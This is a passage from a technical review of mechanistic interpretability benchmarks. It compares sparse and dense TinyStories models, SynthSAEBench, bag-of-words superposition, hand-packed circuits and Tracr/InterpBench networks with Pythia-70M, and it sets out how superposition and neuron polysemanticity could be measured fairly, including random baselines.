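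The shares also measure which neurons are active together, not which neurons cause others to fire. Up to eight sparse neurons fire at once, so if a dense neuron responds to one of them, part of that response is attributed to the others. Korznikov and colleagues found that sparse neurons that often fire together have similar footprints, and concluded that the dense layer merges features that co-occur. The similarity is partly built into the measure, because two sparse neurons that always fired together would have identical footprints however the dense layer worked.

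The shares also can't show whether the dense layer dropped a feature, because they sum to 1 even for a sparse neuron that the layer ignores. The layer may have dropped some, since it was trained on squared error. As mentioned earlier, networks trained that way to compute 100 features with too few neurons learned only half of them.

The weights provide better evidence. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weight vectors of the sparse neurons in proportion to their shares, and compared the result with the dense neuron's actual weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, against 0.15 when they shuffled the data. This combination was predicted from activity alone, which matters because some combination of 8,192 vectors in 256 dimensions could probably match any weight vector. The match is still far from complete, since a cosine of 0.60 means the predicted mixture accounts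 for 36% of the weight vector's squared length.

It is also unclear how closely this layer resembles one in an ordinary language model, because it was trained to imitate another layer and never to predict text. Korznikov and colleagues treat the compression as an analogue of what happens in large models, but this assumes that an ordinary MLP approximates a much wider sparse one, which is the superposition hypothesis. The experiment shows what polysemantic neurons could look like if the hypothesis is right. It would help to score the dense neurons with AutoInterp and compare them with the 0.605 of an ordinary layer of that size, and to put the dense layer back into the model and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

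### Planted features without a network

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso define the features themselves, so they don't have to infer them. Their benchmark, SynthSAEBench, generates activation vectors without a trained network. For each vector, the generator first samples which of the 16,384 features fire. Each feature has its own firing probability, and some tend to fire together. The generator then draws a strength for each active feature and applies a hierarchy, so that "poodle", for example, can fire only if "dog" does, and never together with "husky". About two thirds of the features belong to such a hierarchy. Finally, the generator multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results. On average, 34 features are active in each vector.

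Researchers can easily adjust the amount of superposition in a benchmark model by changing its number of dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the width from 1,536 down to 256, which raised the number of features per dimension from about 11 to 64. As overlap increased, most SAEs reconstructed the activations less well. The Matching Pursuit SAE reconstructed them better but matched the true features worse, so the researchers could tell that it was exploiting the overlap. They couldn't have done this experiment on a language model, because its features are unknown and they couldn't vary the overlap independently.

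Linear classifiers trained on the activations detected the planted features with an average F1 of 0.974 despite the overlap, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. So the SAEs' errors don't mean that the information is missing from the activations.

But no later layer uses these activations, so the benchmark can't test methods that find circuits or predict the effect of an intervention. It also has no neurons, only arbitrary axes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows which settings would be realistic, because the true number of features in a language model and the correlations between them are unknown.

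The generator's feature directions are probably unrealistic. It draws them at random and then pushes them apart, so "poodle" is no closer to "dog" than to any other feature. In language models, related features often have similar directions.

### Word features from real text

In Bag-of-Words Superposition, the network learns the directions during training, and the features come from real text. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* introduced this setting in March 2026. The features are the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words like "the". Each input covers 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, and a feature is 1 if its word appears there and 0 otherwise. The network is Elhage and colleagues' toy model.

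In the standard version of that toy model, the features are independent, so interference is just noise, but when features are correlated, interference can be useful. Suppose "Lennon" and "McCartney" always appeared together. The layer could give both words the same direction, with a length of 0.71. When both are present, each word's readout gets 0.5 from the word itself and 0.5 from the other word, for the correct total of 1. If only one were present, both readouts would be 0.5, so the arrangement works only if the words appear together.

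This arrangement also requires smaller weights, because its two squared lengths add up to 1, whereas those of two separate directions of length 1 add up to 2. A training penalty on large weights therefore favours such arrangements, and so does a narrow layer. Words with related meanings formed clear clusters in a layer with 200 dimensions and weaker ones in a layer with 800, but the clusters returned at 800 when the researchers added the penalty.

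Words related to the Beatles show the effect in real text. The network reconstructed them fairly well in context, explaining more than half of their variance, but barely reconstructed them when they appeared alone. In 81% of the test samples that contained "Beatles", interference from the surrounding words improved its reconstruction. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the bias and the ReLU suppressed the interference that would have falsely signalled it.

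In the 800-dimensional model, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. That is about 4,600 recoverable words, or 5.7 per dimension, though the threshold for counting a word as recovered was fairly low.

Norm per width, one of the metrics described earlier, can miss even a lot of superposition when there is helpful interference. If a layer relies entirely on helpful interference, the squared lengths of the feature directions add up to the number of dimensions, so the norm per width is 1 no matter how many features the layer represents. Earlier, 80 independent features in 20 dimensions also gave a norm per width of 1, but those features couldn't be recovered, whereas correlated features can be because they carry less information in total.

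Many algorithmic benchmarks use randomly generated sequences, which have few correlations of this kind. Networks trained on them would therefore gain little from helpful interference, even if they were narrow enough to need superposition. They can still produce geometry that looks similar. The same paper trained a network to add numbers and keep the remainder, and the numbers formed a circle, much as the months do in the word model. The months form a circle because neighbouring months often occur in the same text. The number pairs had no such correlation, and their circle came from a sine and a cosine that the network needed for its calculation. Counting each number on that circle as a separate feature would greatly overstate superposition.

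Like the older toy model, this one only reconstructs its input. It also applies no nonlinear function to the compressed layer, so the layer has no neurons in the strict sense.

### Computing with shared neurons

Setting a model's weights by hand can produce polysemantic neurons that carry out a known computation. The simplest constructions compute logical ANDs, where an output is 1 if two particular features are both present and 0 otherwise. In the construction from *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni et al., 2024), each neuron adds up a random set of features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU.

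A neuron connected to features A, B and C outputs 0 if only one is present and 1 if any two are, so it responds to three different pairs. Averaging all the neurons connected to both A and B recovers "A and B". Other pairs also activate some of these neurons, but rarely enough of them to matter if few features are present. The word-pair neurons in the Pythia models seem to work in much the same way.

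The construction guarantees that every readout is within a chosen error of the right answer. An error below one half is harmless if the next step rounds the result to 0 or 1. But the guarantee is only useful for enormous networks. Shi and colleagues point out that the width in the proof grows with the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that eighth power is about 25 billion, before constant factors.

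Adler and Shavit's construction in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024) gives exact answers after rounding, so errors don't accumulate no matter how many layers are chained. The basic version allows at most two features to be active at once. They also proved that a network of fixed depth and precision that can be set up to compute any list of *n* ANDs must be at least about √(*n* log *n*) wide. The number of features a layer can compute therefore grows roughly with the square of its width, while the number it can store grows exponentially.

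The required width also depends on what counts as an acceptable error. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, compared two requirements for reading all pairwise ANDs from one layer: that the expected number of errors approaches zero, and that all outputs are almost always correct. The first can require twice the width, because a rare input can cause many errors at once and raise the expected number.

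### Packing whole circuits into one network

*Circuits in Superposition*, a 2024 post from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, extended these ideas from single ANDs to small neural networks. Its calculation for several layers was wrong, and the noise would have grown too quickly. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) presents a corrected version.

The aim is to fit *T* circuits, each with *d* neurons per layer, into a network with *D* neurons per layer, where *D* is less than *Td*. At most *z* circuits are active on any input. The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several network neurons and reads it back by averaging the copies. Two circuit neurons never share more than one network neuron, which limits how much any one circuit can disturb another.

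Even so, active circuits leak some signal into inactive ones that share their neurons. In the next layer, that signal leaks back into the active circuits as noise. The construction works only if inactive circuits ignore small inputs, so that most of the noise disappears on the way. The typical error in an active circuit at layer *l*, from the second layer onward, is then proportional to

√((l − 1)zT) × d/D

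Even the worst errors stay smaller than the signal only if *T* is at most about D²/(z²d²), ignoring logarithmic factors. With *D* = 1,000, *d* = 4 and one active circuit (*z* = 1), the limit would be 62,500 circuits.

*Rotations in Superposition* tested the method by packing 557 small circuits into one network. Each circuit had four neurons per layer, and the network had 1,000 per layer. Each circuit neuron was copied onto six network neurons, so each network neuron served about 13 circuits and was polysemantic by design. Each circuit had an on/off switch and a two-dimensional vector. If the switch was on, the circuit rotated the vector by a fixed angle at every layer.

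The average circuit did better than a constant guess for three of the five rotations, or four when only one circuit was active at a time. The worst-case results were much poorer. When one circuit was active at a time, all 557 worked for two rotations, but when three were active, at least one failed at the first rotation. Errors of up to 0.25 had no effect on the switches, but larger ones passed through to the next layer, turned on neurons that should have been silent, and let in more noise. The authors call this runaway process a "seizure".

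In the discussion below the post, one author says the framework works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For this network, that means fewer than 250 circuits, but 250 would fit without sharing any neurons. At a width of 10,000, the same limit would allow 25,000 circuits, ten times as many as would fit without sharing. So this method can produce reliable computation with heavy sharing only in networks much wider than today's planted-circuit benchmarks. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a different, noise-free construction that works only if one circuit is active at a time.

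### Does training produce the same kind of sharing?

Training can also produce neurons that share computations. One example is the network mentioned earlier that learned all 100 features when trained on the fourth power of the error. It uses 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs. Shi and colleagues report that each input uses 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron serves 10 to 12 inputs. When researchers copied the activity pattern of one input onto the neurons of another, the output moved to the second input in every pair tested. The task is trivial but known, the neurons are polysemantic, and researchers have worked out how the network shares them.

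In an earlier experiment with the same numbers of inputs and neurons, the network had a lower loss than one that computed 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the rest. Braun and colleagues concluded that the network was computing more functions than it had neurons. But Bhagat and colleagues later found that the target had accidentally included a mixture of the inputs, and that the advantage disappeared without that mixture. A low loss is therefore not enough to show that a benchmark network computes in superposition.

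Probes can mislead in a similar way. Shi and colleagues note that probes can read all pairwise ANDs even from suitable random networks. If a probe finds an AND in a benchmark network, researchers still have to check whether later layers use it.

The number of layers may matter too. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the AND problem, whereas the theoretical constructions rely on most weights being zero. Preliminary experiments by an author of *Circuits in Superposition 2* suggest a possible explanation. In them, one-layer toy networks learned to use few neurons per circuit only when the inputs contained noise like that from earlier layers. A benchmark with a single noiseless layer may therefore share neurons between circuits differently from the middle layers of a language model.

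### Comparing the four designs

| Design | Known features | Known computation | Natural data | Adjustable superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer and its dense copy | Sparse neurons are known, their meanings are inferred | Each MLP's output is an exact sum, but circuits have to be found | Children's stories written by GPT-4 | Possible by changing the copy's width |
| SynthSAEBench | Yes | None | No, but it imitates some statistics of language | Yes, by changing the width |
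| Bag-of-Words Superposition | Yes, words | Reconstruction only | Wikipedia text without word order | Yes, through the width and the penalty on weights |
| Packed circuits | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, until noise overwhelms the circuits |

Packed circuits are the only one of these benchmarks with complete ground truth for both features and computation. They are the best choice for testing whether a circuit-finding method can handle polysemantic neurons, but success on them would be little evidence that the method can handle correlated features or natural text. The dense copy of the Sparse Transformer uses the most natural data, but its ground truth is the least complete.

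It is also unclear how much sharing would be realistic. *Rotations in Superposition* gives reasons to doubt that language models come close to the theoretical limit on packed circuits. It suggests that much of what a model memorises isn't independent. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" can share the neurons that produce "Paris". One author reports, from very early results, that splitting the weights of models like GPT-2 small into simple components rarely produced more components than a layer has neurons.

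The counts of 13 circuits, 10 to 12 inputs and 150 sparse neurons per neuron don't show whether benchmark models can have realistic polysemanticity, because they measure different things and none comes from an ordinary language model. One could get a comparable figure by training a wide transcoder on an ordinary dense TinyStories layer and calculating the same shares between its latents and the layer's neurons. Finding that each neuron again drew on about 150 latents at the same ratio of widths would mean little by itself, for the reason given earlier. It would be more useful to check whether each latent again had a footprint of about 20 neurons, and whether the mixture predicted the neurons' weights as well as it did in the distilled layer.

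## What must be equal before the two kinds of model can be compared?

No study seems to have made the same measurement, with the same settings, on a planted-circuit network and on a language model of similar size. Two studies come close. Bereska and colleagues calculated ψ, the number of effective features divided by the width, for compressed Tracr models, same-task controls and Pythia-70M, but they used different SAEs, layers and amounts of data for Pythia. Korznikov and colleagues scored the neurons of the Sparse Transformer and of ordinary TinyStories models in the same way, but the Sparse Transformer has no planted circuit.

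Khan and colleagues describe InterpBench networks as close to "naturally trained transformers", but the evidence for this comes only from same-task controls.

### What counts as similar size?

Total parameter counts are misleading for small models because so many of the parameters depend on vocabulary size. A transformer layer with four MLP neurons per dimension has about 12 × width² weights. Pythia-70M has six layers of width 512, so its layers have about 19 million weights. Most of its 70 million parameters are in the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The InterpBench network for indirect objects also has six layers, but its width is 64, so its layers have only about 0.3 million weights. At that width, input embeddings would add 3.2 million parameters for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but only 320 for a vocabulary of five. Two networks with identical layers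 can therefore differ more than tenfold in total size.

Matching the width would not be enough, although it seems more natural because ψ divides by it. Two networks of the same width can have very different numbers of features to represent. The compiled reversal program uses only 45 dimensions. If each of them counted as a feature, a reversal network of width 64 would have 45/64, or about 0.7, features per dimension, so superposition would be unnecessary however it was trained. A language model of width 64 with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have about 780 tokens per dimension, before counting anything it learns about context.

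The most relevant size is therefore the number of features the task requires per dimension of the network's width. Pythia-70M had at least 11 effective features per dimension at its peak. To reach that ratio, a planted-circuit network of width 64 would need about 700 features, or 59 tasks if each contributed 12 features that no other task used. If only one task were active at a time, each task's features would also be absent from over 98% of inputs, which would make superposition much easier.

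Nobody knows how many features a language model's task requires, and an estimate based on ψ would assume the answer to the question. Researchers could instead match the pressure on the two networks by training each at several widths and comparing them at the widths where narrowing starts to hurt performance by a similar amount.

The result can change noticeably depending on which property is matched. The Sparse Transformer's AutoInterp score is 43% higher than the score of the dense model with the same loss, but only 30% higher than the score of the dense model with the same number of neurons. Both comparisons are valid but measure different things, so it makes sense to report both.

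### The dictionary limits the answer

F, the number of effective features, cannot exceed the number of latents, so ψ cannot exceed the number of latents per dimension. Bereska and colleagues used 100 latents for every Tracr model and 32,768 for each part of Pythia-70M.

| | Reversal, width 45 | Reversal, width 12 | Pythia-70M, width 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 100 | 100 | 32,768 |
| Highest possible ψ | 2.2 | 8.3 | 64 |
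| Highest measured ψ | about 0.3 | about 1 | 11 or 20 |
| F as a share of the latents | 12% | 12% | 17% or 31% |

The limit on ψ does not explain the low values for reversal. At a width of 12, ψ was about 1, well below its limit of 8.3, and at a width of 45 it was only about an eighth of its limit.

But the limit makes the raw ratios unsuitable for direct comparison. If the 45-dimensional model had contained 11 features per dimension, like Pythia, it would have had 495 features, but ψ measured with a 100-latent SAE could not have exceeded 2.2. Pythia's ψ would have had the same limit if its SAEs had had as few latents per dimension.

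The similarity of the shares in the last row is also a concern. If every SAE spread its activation evenly over a seventh of its latents, regardless of the model, ψ would be 0.3 for the 45-dimensional model and 9 for Pythia. Dictionary size can't be the whole explanation, because F for reversal fell when the width dropped below 12, even though the dictionary stayed the same size. But nobody knows how much of Pythia's F depends on its SAE having 32,768 latents.

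Evidence from another small language model suggests that the dependence could be large. Shi and colleagues describe work by Bushnaq and colleagues on a four-layer model with about 67 million parameters, where the number of transcoder latents in use grew with the size of the dictionary. Bushnaq and colleagues also split the model's weights directly into simple components. When they varied the number of available components by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. These are raw counts rather than values of F, but a count that doesn't depend on the dictionary would be much better for comparing models.

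Shares of latents may also be more stable than counts. In Ait Hou and Hwa's tests on GPT-2, for example, the share of latents that ignored a word's sense barely changed with dictionary size.

The effect of an L1 penalty depends on the scale of the activations, so using the same penalty for both models isn't enough to make them comparable. Multiplying all activations by 10 multiplies the squared error by 100 but the penalty by only 10, so the penalty becomes ten times weaker relative to the error. Rescaling both models' activations to the same average length before training the SAEs would remove much of this difference.

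### Few inputs and one layer

The Tracr tasks have only 5⁵ = 3,125 full-length sequences, and the activations vary even less. In the compiled reversal model, the residual stream at each position depends only on the position, the token there and the token the model copies from the opposite position. Four positions have 25 combinations of tokens each, and the middle position has five because the model copies the token already there. The residual stream therefore takes only 105 different values, excluding the one for the start marker.

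An SAE with 100 latents could almost memorize these 105 vectors by giving each one its own latent. F would then be close to 100, so memorization would raise ψ and cannot explain the low values. But memorization would become a serious problem if researchers gave both kinds of model the same number of latents per dimension. With 64 per dimension, as for Pythia, the SAE for the 45-dimensional model would have 2,880 latents for 105 vectors.

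The texts used for Pythia contain up to about 2.5 million tokens, assuming four characters per token. Matching the dictionaries therefore also requires a larger algorithmic task. Reversing sequences of ten tokens, with 100 possible tokens, would produce 100,000 different vectors.

The layers were also chosen differently. The Tracr values come from the residual stream after the final layer, whereas Pythia's 11 and 20 come from the output of an early MLP, which had the highest value of the 19 places measured. The highest of 19 noisy estimates tends to be larger than a single estimate, even if the models don't differ. A fair comparison would use the final residual stream in both models, or all 19 places in both.

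Researchers need to measure polysemanticity in the hidden neurons of the MLPs, not in the residual stream. The InterpBench network for indirect objects and Pythia-70M at least have the same ratio of hidden neurons to residual stream dimensions, four to one.

### Random baselines

A score is informative only if a model or dictionary that has learned nothing would get a different one. ψ can fail this test. Suppose the activations are pure noise, spread equally in all directions, and the SAE's latents are random directions of equal length with the same threshold. On average, every latent has the same total activation, so F equals the number of latents. With 64 latents per dimension, ψ would be 64, although the activations contain no features.

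Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested several standard SAE scores with partly random dictionaries. They trained three restricted versions of SAEs on Gemma 2 2B. The first froze the decoder's directions at their random starting values, and the second froze the encoder's. The third let the decoder's directions move, but only while each kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. This third version's scores were close to those of ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on AutoInterp, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts.

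Even under this restriction, each latent could have learned a lot about a feature. A direction can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. Gemma's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, so almost every feature is nearly perpendicular to a given random direction.

The fully frozen versions are a better baseline, and they did worse on some tests. At the setting where an ordinary SAE explained 85% of the variance, they explained 58% and 60%, and they scored about 0.1 lower on editing. But on sparse probing, even completely random decoder directions could match an ordinary SAE, with a score of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. The same could happen when searching a wide MLP for the best neuron, so a language model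 with more neurons has an unfair advantage over a small benchmark network.

Random dictionaries show how much a score depends on training the SAE, but measuring how much it depends on training the model requires randomizing the model's weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the trained embeddings and randomized the rest. In a third, they used Pythia's weights from before training.

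For the largest models, SAEs trained on the random networks had AutoInterp scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained networks. The gap was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M, so this baseline may be more informative at the sizes relevant here. Latents from the random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens, while those from the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

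Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks partly preserve superposition that is already in the input. If the input is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which has the same features in different directions. Some of Pythia's high ψ may therefore come from putting a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens into 512 dimensions rather than from what the layers compute. Nobody seems to have calculated F for a random Pythia model.

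The Tracr results need this baseline too. An untrained network on the reversal task still receives five kinds of token at five positions, so an SAE might find about ten features in it. Bereska and colleagues' counts of 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting are close to that, so they may partly reflect the inputs rather than the algorithm.

Random networks are especially useful when researchers know what the model should represent. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karvonen and colleagues checked whether SAE latents identified properties of the board in transformers trained to predict chess moves. The average score was 0.48 for the trained model and 0.11 for a random one. But scores can also be high because a property is obvious from the input. In an early layer, a score for reconstructing the board fell from 0.52 to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting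 squares. Similarly, a probe for a planted-circuit variable such as "the current token is x" could find it even in an untrained network.

*SAEBench* reports that, on one of its metrics, SAEs for an untrained Pythia-1B scored higher than SAEs for the trained model. The metric measures changes in the accuracy of probes, which started out much less accurate on the untrained model. Scores that depend on each model's starting accuracy could be just as misleading when one model reverses lists and the other predicts text.

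### A fair comparison

A fair experiment would use the same architecture for a planted-circuit network, a control that does the same task without a planted circuit, and a language model. The control would separate the effect of planting the circuit from the effect of the task and data.

The InterpBench network for identifying indirect objects is a good starting point because it reads English sentences. Gupta and colleagues applied the intervention losses only to the last token and trained the network to predict the other tokens in the ordinary way, so it is already a tiny language model for one kind of sentence. Researchers would train the control on the same sentences without the intervention losses, and the language model on simple stories with the same vocabulary. Because a single circuit may need too few features, they should also plant many circuits in one network and repeat the experiment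 at several widths.

For the layer-level measurement, all three versions should have SAEs with the same number of latents per dimension, trained on rescaled activations from the same places. Ideally, researchers would try several dictionary sizes, such as 4, 16 and 64 latents per dimension, and compare how F changes with size. If F levels off in one model but keeps growing in another, there is no single value of ψ to compare. Researchers should also report how much variance each SAE explains, since missed features lower F.

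A shared vocabulary also makes it possible to measure the packing degree, the number of overlapping features per dimension that a decoder can recover. Shi and colleagues proposed this measure and found no reported values for the trained networks they surveyed. They recommend fixing the distribution of the features, the required accuracy and the type of decoder before comparing results. The list of features could include the current token, the previous token, and whether a name has appeared before. This list would be incomplete for the language model, so the measured packing degree would be a lower limit there.

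To measure individual neurons, researchers could use single-neuron sparse probing with the same list, resampling inputs so that each feature is equally common in every version. They could also use AutoInterp, since the inputs are English, but they would have to compare its scores with those for shuffled descriptions. Using both metrics matters because a low AutoInterp score may only mean that a neuron is hard to describe.

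Each version needs several training runs, and each network needs several SAEs. Bereska and colleagues trained separate compression matrices in five trials for Tracr, but for Pythia they only shuffled the texts three times, using the same model and SAEs. Shuffling doesn't show how much F varies between SAEs or between trained models. Shi and colleagues describe an audit of SAEBench by Chanin, in which repeated measurements of the same SAE had a standard deviation of 0.2% for some scores and as much as 23% for others. By the audit's rule, two single measurements must differ by about 3.9 standard deviations to count as reliably different, which is about 90% for the noisiest score.

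Finally, researchers should repeat every measurement on versions of the networks with random weights, and every SAE measurement with frozen random dictionaries. None of this would take much compute. Gupta and colleagues usually trained a network in one to eight hours on a single GPU, and the language models would be small too.

### Which measurements exist?

The table shows what researchers have measured so far. "Empty" means no such measurement seems to exist. The last column covers networks with random weights.

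| Network | Superposition in a layer | Polysemanticity of neurons | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, uncompressed | ψ about 0.3 for reversal (Bereska and colleagues) | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Tracr, compressed | ψ at most about 1 (Bereska and colleagues), some overlapping directions (Lindner and colleagues) | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Same-task controls for Tracr | 12 and 10 effective features (Bereska and colleagues) | **Empty** | **Empty** |
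| InterpBench, one circuit per network | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| Same-task controls for InterpBench | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| SIIT networks with several circuits | **Empty** | **Empty** | **Empty** |
| 557 circuits packed by hand | 2.2 circuit neurons per network neuron, by design | About 13 circuits per neuron, by design | Not needed |
| Sparse Transformer, no planted circuit | 32 output vectors per dimension, by design | AutoInterp 0.866 (Korznikov and colleagues) | **Empty** |
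| Dense TinyStories models | **Empty** | AutoInterp 0.565 to 0.667 (Korznikov and colleagues) | **Empty** |
| Pythia-70M | ψ of 11 or 20 at its peak (Bereska and colleagues) | Selected neurons only (Gurnee and colleagues) | For SAE scores, but not for ψ or neurons (Heap and colleagues) |
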